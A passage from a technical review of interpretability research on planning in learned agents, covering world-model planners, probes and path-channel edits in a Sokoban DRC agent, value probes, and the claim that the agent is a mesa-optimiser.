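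Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall with DINO-WM, without replanning:

| Change | Success |
|---|---:|
| None | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop at the refinement that worked best on other problems | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five predictors disagree | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain the model on corrected positions | 82% |

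The *round-trip check* uses a small additional network that estimates, from two successive states, the sum of the five actions between them. The planner applies this network to the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions do not match the estimates. This catches plans that reach the goal only in the model's predictions, because their actions often don't fit the predicted movements. But the check can also lower the success rate where the original planner works well. On PushT with JEPA-WM, success fell from 67% to 52%.

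Ensembles have similar limits. On Wall, Zhang and colleagues averaged five predictions for each candidate. This raised success after 30 refinements from 35.6% to 50.8%, but it took more computation and still fell short of the peak. In LeWM, a penalty for disagreement among predictions raised success by up to 3.3 percentage points on Reacher, where a simulated arm must reach a target, but lowered it by 13.4 points on TwoRoom, a navigation task. Such a penalty can make the planner reject plans that would have worked, because their predictions are uncertain.

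A planner can also learn to avoid misleading plans. Chen compared two planners on 16 PushT scenes using the same world model. Chen's own planner solved 8, while a released planner called LePlanner solved all 16 in about a tenth of the planning time. LePlanner's training discouraged actions unlike those in the data and rewarded staying at the goal. LePlanner is also a much larger network and was trained on different data, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

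## Reading the plan from the hidden state as computation proceeds

Researchers can use probes to read a plan from the DRC's hidden state after every tick and watch the plan change while the agent computes, even though the DRC, unlike a trajectory optimiser, keeps no list of candidate plans.

### The square-by-square probes

Bush and colleagues, like Taufeeque and colleagues, trained probes that predict the agent's future actions one square at a time. The *box-direction probe* predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, or "never" if it won't. The *agent-direction probe* does the same for the agent's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues predict the direction in which the agent will next leave the square, while Bush and colleagues predict the direction from which it will next step onto the square.

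Suppose the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square down. The correct answer is "right" for the box's starting square and the next one, "down" for the square after that, and "never" everywhere else if no other box moves. The answers trace the box's route when drawn as arrows. After the first push, the answer for the starting square changes to "never".

The smallest probes that Bush and colleagues use take as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at the square in question. Such a probe cannot compute a route, because its only information about the rest of the board is what the network has already brought to that square. If it correctly outputs "right" for an empty square far from any box, the network has computed the route.

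The comparison probe that Bush and colleagues trained on the raw observation did far worse than the hidden-state probe. Adding the eight surrounding squares to each probe's input helped the observation probe considerably but barely helped the hidden-state probe, so the network seems to store its prediction for a square at that square. The observation probe is a weak baseline, though, because even the larger version uses only nine squares. A big enough network could predict many of the moves from the whole board, as the DRC itself does.

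The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets but often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow partway along a route. Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in the box routes than in the agent's path, where most mistakes involve walking between pushes. They suggest that the agent mainly plans the box routes and then adds its own movements where needed. In the reconstructed agent, Taufeeque and colleagues also read box directions more accurately than agent directions, with F1 scores of 86.4% and 72.3%.

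### How the plan grows

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each tick. The probes' F1 score rose over the ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in the reconstructed agent. They also found that the plans became longer, which they measured by following the arrows from each box and counting the squares.

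A rising F1 score means that the hidden state predicts the agent's later behaviour better, not that the plan has improved. An agent that quickly settled on a fatal push and then made it would also score highly. The evidence that plans improve comes from how the agent plays. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but fails with none. On these levels, the agent places its first box about four steps too early without thinking steps, and the thinking steps prevent this.

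The corridor levels described earlier show how a growing plan can prevent such a mistake. In the versions with a corridor of length 14, the path read from the hidden state after three ticks leads straight into the nearby box. Following it would push the box onto the entrance target and block the corridor. During the thinking steps, another part of the path grows backward from the box at the far end. When it reaches the entrance, the plan changes so that the agent pushes the nearby box out of the way. Bush and colleagues show this happening in five levels, all of which the agent solves only when given thinking steps.

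In other levels, Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from boxes, backward from targets, and in several places during the same tick. They compare this to *bidirectional search*, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. They give five examples of each pattern, all from levels they built to make the plans easy to see. The examples show that the patterns occur, but not how common they are on ordinary levels.

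### Growth during pacing

If the agent paces to gain time for planning, its plan should be poor when the pacing begins and improve as the pacing continues. Taufeeque and colleagues paired each step in a cycle with a step outside a cycle from the same time step of another episode. The table shows their results on hard levels.

| | In cycles | Matched ordinary steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| F1 score at the first step of the cycle | 51.1% | 68.1% |
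| Increase in F1 per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Increase in plan length per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

On medium levels, the F1 score rose by 1.40 points per step in cycles and 0.84 outside them.

The agent does tend to pace when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is harder to interpret, because a poor plan has more room to improve. At the start of a cycle, the score is 48.9 points short of perfect, and a gain of 0.96 closes about 2.0% of that gap. On ordinary steps, the gap is 31.9 points, and a gain of 0.60 closes about 1.9% of it, which is almost the same proportion. The difference in length may also be partly because the agent doesn't push boxes while pacing. On an ordinary step it may push one, which removes a square from the remaining plan.

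Matching the steps by F1 score as well as by time would show whether plans really develop faster during cycles. The explanation that the agent paces to gain time does not require plans to develop faster, because pacing is useful if the plan improves at all before the agent makes a push it cannot undo.

### A network without memory

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a feed-forward network with nine blocks of convolutional layers and about 3.07 million parameters. It solves 59.4% of the medium validation levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC. A box-direction probe that reads all the ResNet's layers reaches an F1 score of 84.5%, almost as high as the DRC probe's, although the two probes were trained on levels of different difficulty.

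The ResNet has no hidden state, so its plan does not improve during the episode, and thinking steps would have no effect. The plan does develop within a single pass. Probes trained on individual layers improve through the first four layers, where the best reaches 63.9%. The probe that reads all layers does much better, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

An accurate probe therefore does not indicate that an agent would benefit from more time, although probe accuracy and this benefit were correlated while Bush and colleagues trained their DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues report how well the probe predicts the ResNet's moves, but they report no interventions on the ResNet, so its plan may affect its behaviour less than the DRC's plan affects the DRC's.

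### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan on two sets of levels, where each level has a short route and a long one. In one set the agent walks the route to reach the boxes, and in the other it pushes a box along the route to a target. At every step, they edited the hidden state to mark the short route as "never". They also wrote in the first move of the long route until the agent made it. As a control, they made edits of similar size using randomly generated probes. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

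| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Edits with the trained probes work much better than random edits, but random edits still send the agent down the long route in about 30% of cases in five of the six comparisons, so some of the successes with trained probes may come from the disturbance alone. Each set of 200 levels also contains only 25 distinct designs, rotated and reflected. Still, the edits write in only the first move of the long route, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the route appears in the hidden state within four steps, so the network extends the edit beyond that first move.

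In a harder test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares at many moments of play on hard levels, using the more precise edit described earlier. They then checked whether the agent's next action changed accordingly.

| Probe | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
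| Next box to be moved | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent-direction probe and the probe for the next box predict quite well, yet edits based on them rarely change what the agent does.

The box-direction edits fail about half the time. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent resists edits that would lead to an obvious deadlock, such as pushing a box against a wall that it later has to leave. They therefore added the *best-case* measure. For each box, they try the three directions other than the planned one and count a success if at least one works without causing an obvious deadlock.

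This raises the score to 82.5%, but three attempts would raise it anyway. If each edit worked 49.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three would work in about 87% of cases. For agent directions, the same calculation gives 19.8%, close to the measured 20.7%. The best-case figures show that the researchers can usually redirect a box in some way, but they don't confirm that deadlocks explain the failures. Testing that would require comparing the success rates of safe and fatal edits.

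Some failures may also occur because the researchers edit the activations on only one square, while those on other squares still encode the old route. The agent often returns to a better plan when the edits stop. In an almost empty level, it pushed a box along an imposed route for four steps, then switched to a shorter one as soon as the researchers stopped editing the hidden state.

The success rates for agent directions, above 90% in one study and 7.1% in the other, come from very different tests. Bush and colleagues suppressed a whole route at every step, in levels where the agent chose between two ways of walking. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square, often when the agent was pushing a box or about to push one. In one of their hand-made levels with two equally good routes, editing the agent directions on the first step was enough to decide which route the agent took. The agent directions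 seem to control behaviour mainly when the box routes leave the choice open.

### Path channels

In their later study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so it forms a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many directly show future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, activations are high at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

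| Group | Channels | Content | Success of edits |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Box movement | 20 | Where boxes will move, by direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move, by direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Routes in two or more directions | – |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | The move it is about to make | 98.9% |
| Next action across the board | 4 | The same, copied to every square | 99.7% |
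| Entities | 8 | Mostly the locations of targets | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern | – |

The 59 *path channels* are the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels. Some hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

The connections between the channels turn a plan into an action. The network copies box routes into the agent-movement channels with a shift of one square, because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it, such as on the square above to push it down. The agent-movement channels also extend a path from the agent to the box. Other channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the board, where the output network reads it. This order supports the suggestion by Bush and colleagues that box routes come first. It also helps explain why editing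 the agent's path has so little effect while a box route is in place.

### Extending and pruning routes

The DRC updates each square with *kernels*, small grids of learned weights for the square and its eight neighbours. The first kernels respond to the picture of the board and activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. *Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen the route. In a "box right" channel, one kernel extends a route forward from a box by passing activation to the square on the right, and another extends a route backward from a target by passing activation to the left.

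In an idealised example, a box is in column 1 of an open row and the target is in column 7. The full route is "right" in columns 1 to 6. The plan starts with column 1, where the box is, and column 6, from which a push would put the box on the target. One update adds columns 2 and 5, and a second adds columns 3 and 4. Extending the route from the box alone would take five updates.

Other kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route normally continues straight ahead until something blocks it. Negative contributions at walls and around boxes and targets stop the route from extending too far.

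On boards much larger than those in training, the activations fade before a long route is complete. The original network fails on a zigzag level once the board is larger than 15 × 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved such levels up to 25 × 25. They had based this change on their account of the mechanism, so its success is good evidence that they understood what limits the network.

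The same kernels can remove a route that runs into a wall. The activation where the route hits the wall becomes strongly negative, and the kernels spread the negative value back along the route. In a 20 × 20 level, a route that grows backward from the target continues straight past a junction, then turns and hits a wall. The negative activation travels back and weakens this branch at the junction. The other branch then grows until it meets the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network continued the route through the wall and failed to find the correct one.

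The researchers repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a route lost more than half its activation in one step after the activation of a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves and 48.9% in the channels for near moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the near-move channels. The test probably overstates the effect of pruning, because changing the sign also adds positive activation that can sustain the route. Setting the negative value to zero instead would remove only the pruning signal.

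### What the earlier probes picked up

In the erasure experiments described earlier, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when the researchers erased the path channels and by only 10.5% when they erased the other channels. This confirms that the path channels hold most of the information the agent carries forward.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes gave weight both to path channels and to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Probes are trained to predict accurately, so they use any channel that helps, whether or not the agent's next move depends on it. This weakens the effect of edits based on those probes. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 1 to each of two channels, and only one of them affects behaviour. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 10 raises each channel by 5. If the probe used only the relevant channel, the edit would raise that channel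 by 10.

They summarise this by saying that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one. The results for agent directions support this claim, since editing the channels succeeds in 53.2% of cases and editing with the probe in 20.7%. For box directions, the figures are 86.3% and 82.5%, so the probe had already found most of the causally relevant information. Both comparisons use the more lenient standard, which counts any alternative direction as a success.

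The researchers found the same mechanism in four more networks, which they trained with different random seeds. They labelled the channels automatically and found between 28 and 36 that store moves in each network. All four networks had similar extension kernels. The exact counts are uncertain because the automatic labels agree only moderately with the manual ones on the original network, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the box and agent channels.

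### Competing plans

Bush and colleagues believe that their agent evaluates its plans. In some levels, the plan first sends a box through a corridor where the agent could not get behind it, then changes to a longer route. In others, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target, then gives one of them a new destination. The agent also finds a way around a wall that the researchers add during the episode.

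Pruning could produce these changes without any comparison of outcomes. A route that hits an obstacle loses its activation, and another route that can grow replaces it. The corridor levels may work in a similar way. The plan changes when the agent's path and the box's route require the same square, and the network can detect this conflict locally without estimating the return of either plan.

When the researchers removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the agent switched its plan to that route in three of their five examples and kept the longer one in the other two. An agent that regularly compared its plan with the alternatives should have noticed the shorter route in all five, although this one may stop looking once it has a complete route.

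In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several plans at once. Their later study, however, found two routes for the same box in the hidden state at once, with the stronger suppressing the weaker, so the network selects between routes at least sometimes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this part of the mechanism "sort of a value function" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. It counts as search by their own definition only if the stronger route is the one with the better predicted outcome.

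One reason for doubt is that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which route the network chooses, even when it doesn't affect which route is best. Another is that the researchers cannot explain how the agent decides to leave one box partway and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. That decision could involve a comparison they have not found.

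Levels with two open routes for one box could provide a stricter test. The routes would look alike near the box, but one would make it impossible to place another box much later. If the network dropped the harmful route before that route met any obstacle or conflicting route, local pruning could not explain the choice.

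## Testing whether the hidden state encodes values

If the DRC chooses the route with the better outcome, its hidden state has to contain some estimate of each route's outcome. Researchers can look for these estimates with a *value probe*, which predicts a return instead of a direction. An accurate value probe may be relying on any of four quantities, one of which doesn't help in choosing a move.

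### Four quantities a value probe might find

In the earlier example with one box left, the player can finish the level with two pushes or step back first. The table gives the values in that position, calculated for flawless play after this move. The current state's value also accounts for a 10% chance that the agent steps back on this move.

| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Critic's estimate for the current state | 10.39, if the critic is accurate |
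| Values of other states | 10.90 after a push, 10.06 after stepping back |
| Values of alternative actions | 10.47 for pushing, 9.66 for stepping back |
| Values of whole competing plans | 10.47 for two pushes, 9.66 for stepping back, returning and pushing twice |

The critic's estimate does not rank the moves. At most, it could affect how long the agent computes, for instance if a low estimate made the agent delay its first push.

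The other three quantities can guide a choice. To use the values of other states, the network also has to predict where each action leads. Pushing is then worth −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.90 = 10.47, and stepping back is worth −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.06 = 9.66. With action values, the network only has to pick the larger number, while plan values also require it to construct the plans first. Action values and plan values are equal in this example because later play is flawless, but they would differ for an agent that often departs from its plans.

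A state in Sokoban includes the positions of the player and all the boxes. With four boxes, an open eight-by-eight area allows about 38 million states. The DRC's hidden state has only 19,200 numbers, so the network cannot store a separate value for every state. It could store values for a simpler problem, such as moving one box while the others stay where they are.

### What value iteration predicts

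*Value iteration* is a standard algorithm for computing the values of all states when the rules of the environment are known. It starts with a guess for each state, usually 0, and repeatedly applies the update

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [r + γVₖ(s′)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of four squares and can move left or right. Moving right from square 4 earns 10 and ends the episode. All other moves earn 0, and the discount is 0.9.

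| Updates | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the second update, moving right from square 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while moving left is still worth 0. Correct values spread one square per update, and a fifth update changes nothing.

With a penalty of 0.1 per move, the values of squares that the reward has not yet reached would also change, to −0.1 after one update and −0.19 after two. So a probe's reading has to reach the correct value, not just change.

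An agent on square 1 cannot tell which direction is better until square 2 has its value, after three updates. An agent that used value iteration would therefore need more thinking steps when the reward is farther away. Bush and colleagues found this pattern in their corridor levels, but an agent that simply lengthens a route by a few squares per tick would produce it as well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test the hidden state directly:

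1. They build levels with one box in a corridor and use a solver to compute the correct value for every square the box could occupy.
2. They train a probe to read these values after many thinking steps, when the computation should be complete.
3. They apply the same probe after each tick. If the network uses value iteration, readings close to the target become correct first, and the correct region grows away from the target at a steady speed.
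4. They lower the reading at one square and watch what happens to the others.

The last step distinguishes the explanations best. In the four-square corridor, suppose the researchers lower the value of square 3 from 9 to 8.5. At the next update, square 3 returns to 9 and square 2 drops from 8.1 to 7.65. One update later, square 2 has recovered and square 1 has dropped from 7.29 to about 6.89. Square 4 never changes. The error moves away from the reward and then disappears. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a route that merely connects a box to a target.

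The network could fail this test and still represent values, because it might estimate them from the layout of the board without passing them from state to state.

### Value probes on the Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues trained value probes on the DRC's hidden state while it played hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode. The probes had to predict the critic's output. Their accuracy is given as R², the share of the variance in that output that the probe explains:

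R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the critic's output)

| Input to the probe | R², depending on the layer |
|---|---:|
| All squares | 97.7–99.7% |
| Average over all squares | 95.2–99.5% |
| A single square | 41.0–79.2% |

The high scores in the first row are expected, because the network calculates the critic's output from the third layer's hidden state. A probe with access to the whole hidden state only has to approximate this short calculation, and it also reproduces the critic's mistakes.

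Averaging over the squares discards the location of everything on the board but barely reduces the accuracy, so the probe doesn't need the location of any route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. With one box left, flawless play is worth about 7.5 if the level takes ten more steps, 4.6 if it takes twenty and 2.6 if it takes thirty, so the number of remaining steps almost determines the value. If a channel is active on the squares of the agent's future path, its average over the board is proportional to the number of those squares, and a linear probe can easily use it.

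Researchers could test the counting explanation by comparing positions that have the same number of squares but different values. Suppose the agent has twenty steps and two boxes left. If it places the first box on step 5 instead of step 19, the return is about 0.31 higher, although the number of steps is the same. A probe that only counts squares would miss this difference. Researchers could also activate path channels on a few squares away from the route. If the critic counts active squares, its output should fall even though the level has not become harder.

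The single-square probe was the most likely to reveal the values of different plans, because its readings can differ between squares on different routes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such differences by eye and found no pattern. They cite this result to support their low-confidence conclusion that the DRC does not search by comparing plans.

This is weak support, because the way the probe was trained made such a pattern hard to find. The probe had to predict the critic's single number at every square of the board, so it did best by giving the same reading everywhere. A fairer test would train a probe on a separate return for each route, which researchers can obtain by making the agent follow each route from the same position.

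### A high R² with no information about the choice

Even a probe trained on action values can reach a high R² without helping to choose an action. Suppose each state offers two actions, one worth 0.2 more than the state's average and the other 0.2 less. The variance within a state is then 0.2² = 0.04. If the state averages have a variance of 9, the total variance is 9.04. A probe that predicts only each state's average would then reach an R² of 9/9.04, or about 0.996, while giving both actions the same value.

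A probe that outputs the state's average for both actions has a mean squared error of 0.04. Its score is

R² = 1 − 0.04 / 9.04 ≈ 99.6%

It gives both actions the same value, so it doesn't show which is better. The actual difference is 0.4, the penalty for four wasted moves in the reconstructed agent's version of Sokoban.

A different probe might add 0.2 to the overall average for the better action and subtract 0.2 for the worse one, regardless of the state's average. Its R² would be only about 0.4%, but it would identify the better action every time.

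Sokoban values also vary much more between positions than between most moves from the same position. The values of a nearly finished position and an unsolvable one can differ by more than 13, while a small detour lowers the value by less than 1. Researchers can avoid the problem by subtracting each state's average over moves from both the true values and the predictions before they calculate R². The first probe then scores 0% and the second 100%.

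### Path-channel strength as a value

In *Interpreting learned search*, a version of their path-channel study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue that the network does contain values that guide its choices. According to them, these values are encoded in the strength of the path channels, the maps in which the network stores its routes.

Each activation in a path channel corresponds to a square and a direction, much as a Q-value corresponds to a state and an action. Activation spreads along routes and obstacles weaken it, so a route's strength depends on what lies along it. That strength also helps determine whether the route survives, because stronger directions suppress weaker ones at the same square.

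The activations also contain information beyond the agent's future moves. Taufeeque and colleagues used linear regression to predict the activations from the board and the agent's future moves. For the box-movement channels, the predicted and actual activations had a correlation of 66.4%, so the regression explained about 44% of the variance. They attribute part of the remainder to routes that the network rejected. If path-channel strength is a value, this remainder should be related to the returns of those routes, which a second regression could test.

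#### The winner-takes-all test

The suppression comes from connections among the short-term path channels. Each channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions at the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. It does not apply to the long-term channels, which hold later moves.

The researchers ran a test on a level where a box had two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the hidden state during the first time step, with similar strengths. Over the next two steps, the route that started downward became dominant and the other disappeared. When the researchers set the connections between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes remained active.

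The test is good evidence that these connections select the route, at least on this level. But the two routes are worth the same, so it provides no evidence that the network selects by value. A fixed difference in the weights broke the tie by making the box-down channels strengthen themselves slightly more than the box-right channels do.

The mechanism appeared early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it from the average weight that connects a channel to itself and the average weight that connects it to other directions:

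(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure rose from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of the two billion training steps. It equals +1 as soon as channels strengthen themselves and weaken their competitors, even slightly, so it shows when the pattern appeared but not how strong it was. The weights kept growing after the measure reached +1.

#### The longer route wins

Another test of the same network shows that the route with the higher activation can be the less valuable one. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to a target, 7 and 13 squares long. They wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, each with two squares missing. The network completed both, then kept the longer route and removed the shorter. The longer route had reached the target with a higher activation, which they attribute to the kernels that extend routes in a straight line.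 When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network kept the shorter route.

If the agent only had to push the box, the short route would be worth about 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. In the first version of the test, the network therefore chose the route worth about 2.0 less.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that path-channel strength does not capture plan length at all, even though training penalises every step. In ordinary play, both routes start growing at the same time and the shorter one usually connects first, so the network tends to take short routes without assigning them a higher value. The experiment used a single level and an artificial hidden state, so it does not show how often the network makes such mistakes in normal play.

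Path channels also match only part of the value-iteration prediction. Routes grow backward from targets, as values would. On a 20 × 20 board, they extend 7 to 10 squares within the first four time steps. But routes also grow forward from boxes, and the activation on that part of a route appears before it has connected to a target, so it cannot be a value computed backward from the reward.

The critic and the path channels therefore seem to have different functions. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels, so its estimate would reflect the length of the plan. Path-channel strength can differ between routes and affects which one remains, but it does not reliably correspond to their returns.

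### The mesa-optimiser claim

Taufeeque and colleagues also conclude that the agent is a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal search. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the concept in 2019. One concern is that such a system's goal could differ from the training objective. Taufeeque and colleagues think the DRC's goal does differ, because path-channel strength ignores the length of a plan, but they consider the difference harmless. They present the agent as proof that mesa-optimisers of this kind exist.

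The first requirement of the claim is that the planning mechanism came from training. This is well supported, since the DRC learned from reward alone. The four networks trained from other random seeds also have similar extension kernels, and most developed the winner-takes-all pattern.

The agent also needs some model of what its moves would do. The extension kernels provide a limited one, because they continue a box's route in directions it could move and stop at walls. However, the network processes each box separately and has no single representation of the board after several pushes. This gap matters because many fatal mistakes in Sokoban involve one box blocking another. The network can handle some of these conflicts, as the corridor levels show, but not by searching through a sequence of complete boards.

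There is less evidence that the network chooses among alternatives. Pruning does not require comparing them, and the evidence that two complete routes compete comes from specially constructed levels.

The least certain premise is that the network chooses according to a goal. In the experiments, it chooses the route that connects sooner or has a higher activation. Its goal could be to find a working route quickly, but it could also behave this way if it had only learned a procedure for connecting boxes to targets and had no internal measure of success. The activation strength does not depend on path length, but this is compatible with both explanations, so it is not good evidence that the network has a slightly different goal.

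A more direct test would use an agent trained on levels where the colour of each target indicates its reward. It would then give the agent two routes of the same length and shape that lead to targets with different rewards. If path-channel strength represents value, it should be greater for the route to the higher-reward target, and swapping the targets' colours should reverse the order.

The DRC is a mesa-optimiser if the definition requires only a learned mechanism that builds routes and selects among them. If the definition also requires the system to evaluate outcomes by a goal it represents internally, the experiments do not establish that the DRC qualifies.

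### Values in transformers that learn in context

An agent can reach distant rewards even when a linear probe cannot read useful values from its hidden state. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on navigation tasks. The network receives a record of earlier exploration in an unfamiliar environment, followed by the agent's current state, and has to output the best action. Each entry in the record contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The network's weights stay fixed during testing, so it has to learn about the new environment from the record alone, which is called *in-context reinforcement learning*.

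In these tasks, a state that is d moves from the reward has the value γᵈ. Fang and Rajan trained linear probes to predict this value from the network's activations for the current state, and tested them on environments that were not in the probes' training data.

#### Grids

The probes worked well on a 5 × 5 grid, with an average error as low as 0.04 when γ = 0.8. But the network also stores the agent's position, from which a probe could estimate the distance to the reward. As a control, Fang and Rajan trained probes on a false value that used the straight-line distance instead of the number of moves. A reward three squares to the right and four up is seven moves away but five units away in a straight line, so the true value is 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 and the false one is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The probes predicted the false values more accurately, so Fang and Rajan conclude that the network represents the geometry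 of the grid rather than the value of its states.

The control is less decisive than it looks because it compares absolute errors. True values on this grid range from about 0.17 to 1, and false values from about 0.28 to 1. A probe could have a smaller error on the false values partly because they vary less. Comparing R² would remove this advantage. Other results still support the paper's conclusion. The direction from the agent to the reward can also be read accurately from the activations, and the network performs worse when the layer that seems to compute this direction cannot access records from near the agent or the reward.

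#### Tree mazes

The second task is a maze that branches in two at each junction. It has seven levels and 127 states, with the reward at the end of one branch. Fang and Rajan report in their main results that the decoded values are reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. In their more detailed analysis, the most accurate probe is informative for only one or two steps.

That probe used γ = 0.4, which makes the values fall quickly with distance from the reward, from 0.4 at one step to 0.16 at two, 0.064 at three and about 0.01 at five. A probe can therefore be accurate on most of the maze by predicting almost zero everywhere. With γ = 0.8, distant states have more distinct values, but R² was at most 53%.

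Only three of the other 126 states lie within two steps of the reward, so values that are informative only there cannot guide the agent through the rest of the maze. Fang and Rajan found evidence that the network instead marks the entries in its record that lie on the path from the start of the maze to the reward. When the current state appears in a marked entry, the network can take the correct branch from that entry. Otherwise, it normally moves back toward the start of the maze.

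Their probe tested for the value of the current state, which is not enough on its own to choose an action. The network might still represent action values in a form that their probe missed or that a linear probe cannot read. But the marked path plausibly explains how the network acts well without them. The DRC may also solve levels without values for its routes, so its good play is not a reason to assume that a better probe would find them.

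### Controls for a value probe

A value probe needs several controls before its accuracy can count as evidence that values guide a choice.

- The values it predicts should come from the agent's actual returns or from an exact solver. If researchers use the critic's output instead, they cannot tell whether the network has any estimate apart from the critic.
- Researchers should compare alternatives from the same position. They can report R² after subtracting the position's average, or count how often the probe ranks the better action or route higher.
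- Simpler probes should receive the number of remaining steps, the number of unplaced boxes or the distance to the goal. The most useful test cases keep these quantities equal while the returns differ.
- The same probe should be trained on a network with random weights. If it does almost as well there, it is probably calculating much of the answer from the board's layout.
- Test levels should be separate from training levels. Neighbouring steps of an episode have similar values and activations, so a probe can look better than it is if some steps from an episode are used for training and others for testing.
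- The probe has to work before the network settles on a route. Afterwards, it could give the chosen route a high value merely because the network has chosen it.

Even if a probe passes all these tests, researchers need to intervene on the hidden state, as with plan probes, to test whether the network uses the values. They could edit the state to raise the probe's output for the weaker alternative and check whether the network switches to it, with a random edit of the same size as a control.

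This intervention is difficult in path channels because the same activations store both the route and its supposed value. Activating new squares encodes a different route, so a change in behaviour would not show that the network had compared values. Researchers could instead multiply all the activations on an existing route by the same factor, which would leave its shape unchanged. If the network then switched routes, the change in activation strength would have caused the switch. Researchers would still have to show that routes with higher returns tend to have stronger activations when nothing has been edited.

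## Planning toward distant goals

An agent can solve a long Sokoban level without planning far ahead, because a series of short-sighted moves sometimes works out. The claim that an agent plans toward distant goals can mean several things:

- It represents actions far ahead. A probe can then read a push from the hidden state long before the push happens.
- It assigns value to far-off outcomes. Some internal quantity then rises or falls with a reward that is still many steps away.
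- It chooses differently now because of far-off outcomes. Its next move would then change if the distant part of the level were different.

An agent can do one of these things without the others. It might store a long route without estimating the value of reaching the end. It might also have learned never to push a box into a corner, which prevents a distant failure even if the agent represents no later action.

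### What a distant reward is worth

At the agent's discount factor of 0.97, the weight of a reward halves about every 23 steps. The bonus of 10 contributes about 2.2 when it is fifty steps away and about 0.5 when it is a hundred steps away.

That is still enough to make caution worthwhile on most levels. Suppose a push immediately earns a reward of 1 for placing a box but makes the level unsolvable. Counting only this reward and the bonus of 10 for finishing, an agent that is sure to finish without the push should refuse it if the bonus is at most 75 steps away. If the bonus is 50 steps away, the agent should refuse if its chance of finishing without the push is above 46%. Taufeeque and colleagues report a median solution length of 30 steps for the unfiltered training levels.

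The agent learned from 20-step segments. If the bonus is 50 steps away, it can affect the training update only through the critic's prediction at the segment's end, so the critic's estimates of distant outcomes matter during training. But the trained agent picks its moves from the policy output, and the experiments on path-channel strength did not show that its stored routes encode values. There is therefore stronger evidence that the agent represents distant actions than that it uses the value of distant outcomes to choose a move.

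### Predicting pushes fifty steps ahead

The box-direction probe predicts at least 90% of box moves fifty steps before they happen. Fifty steps is longer than the whole solution of a typical training level, but the probe predicts only a direction for each square, not when the push will happen. If the last box has only one open route to its target, the probe can read that route at the start of the level. The pushes of that box then count as predicted fifty steps ahead only because the agent moves three other boxes first.

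Many pushes are also forced. A box in a narrow corridor can only move along it, and a box may have just one route to the only target it can reach. Suppose 80% of distant pushes are forced and the probe gets them all right, while on the rest it guesses between two directions. Its accuracy is

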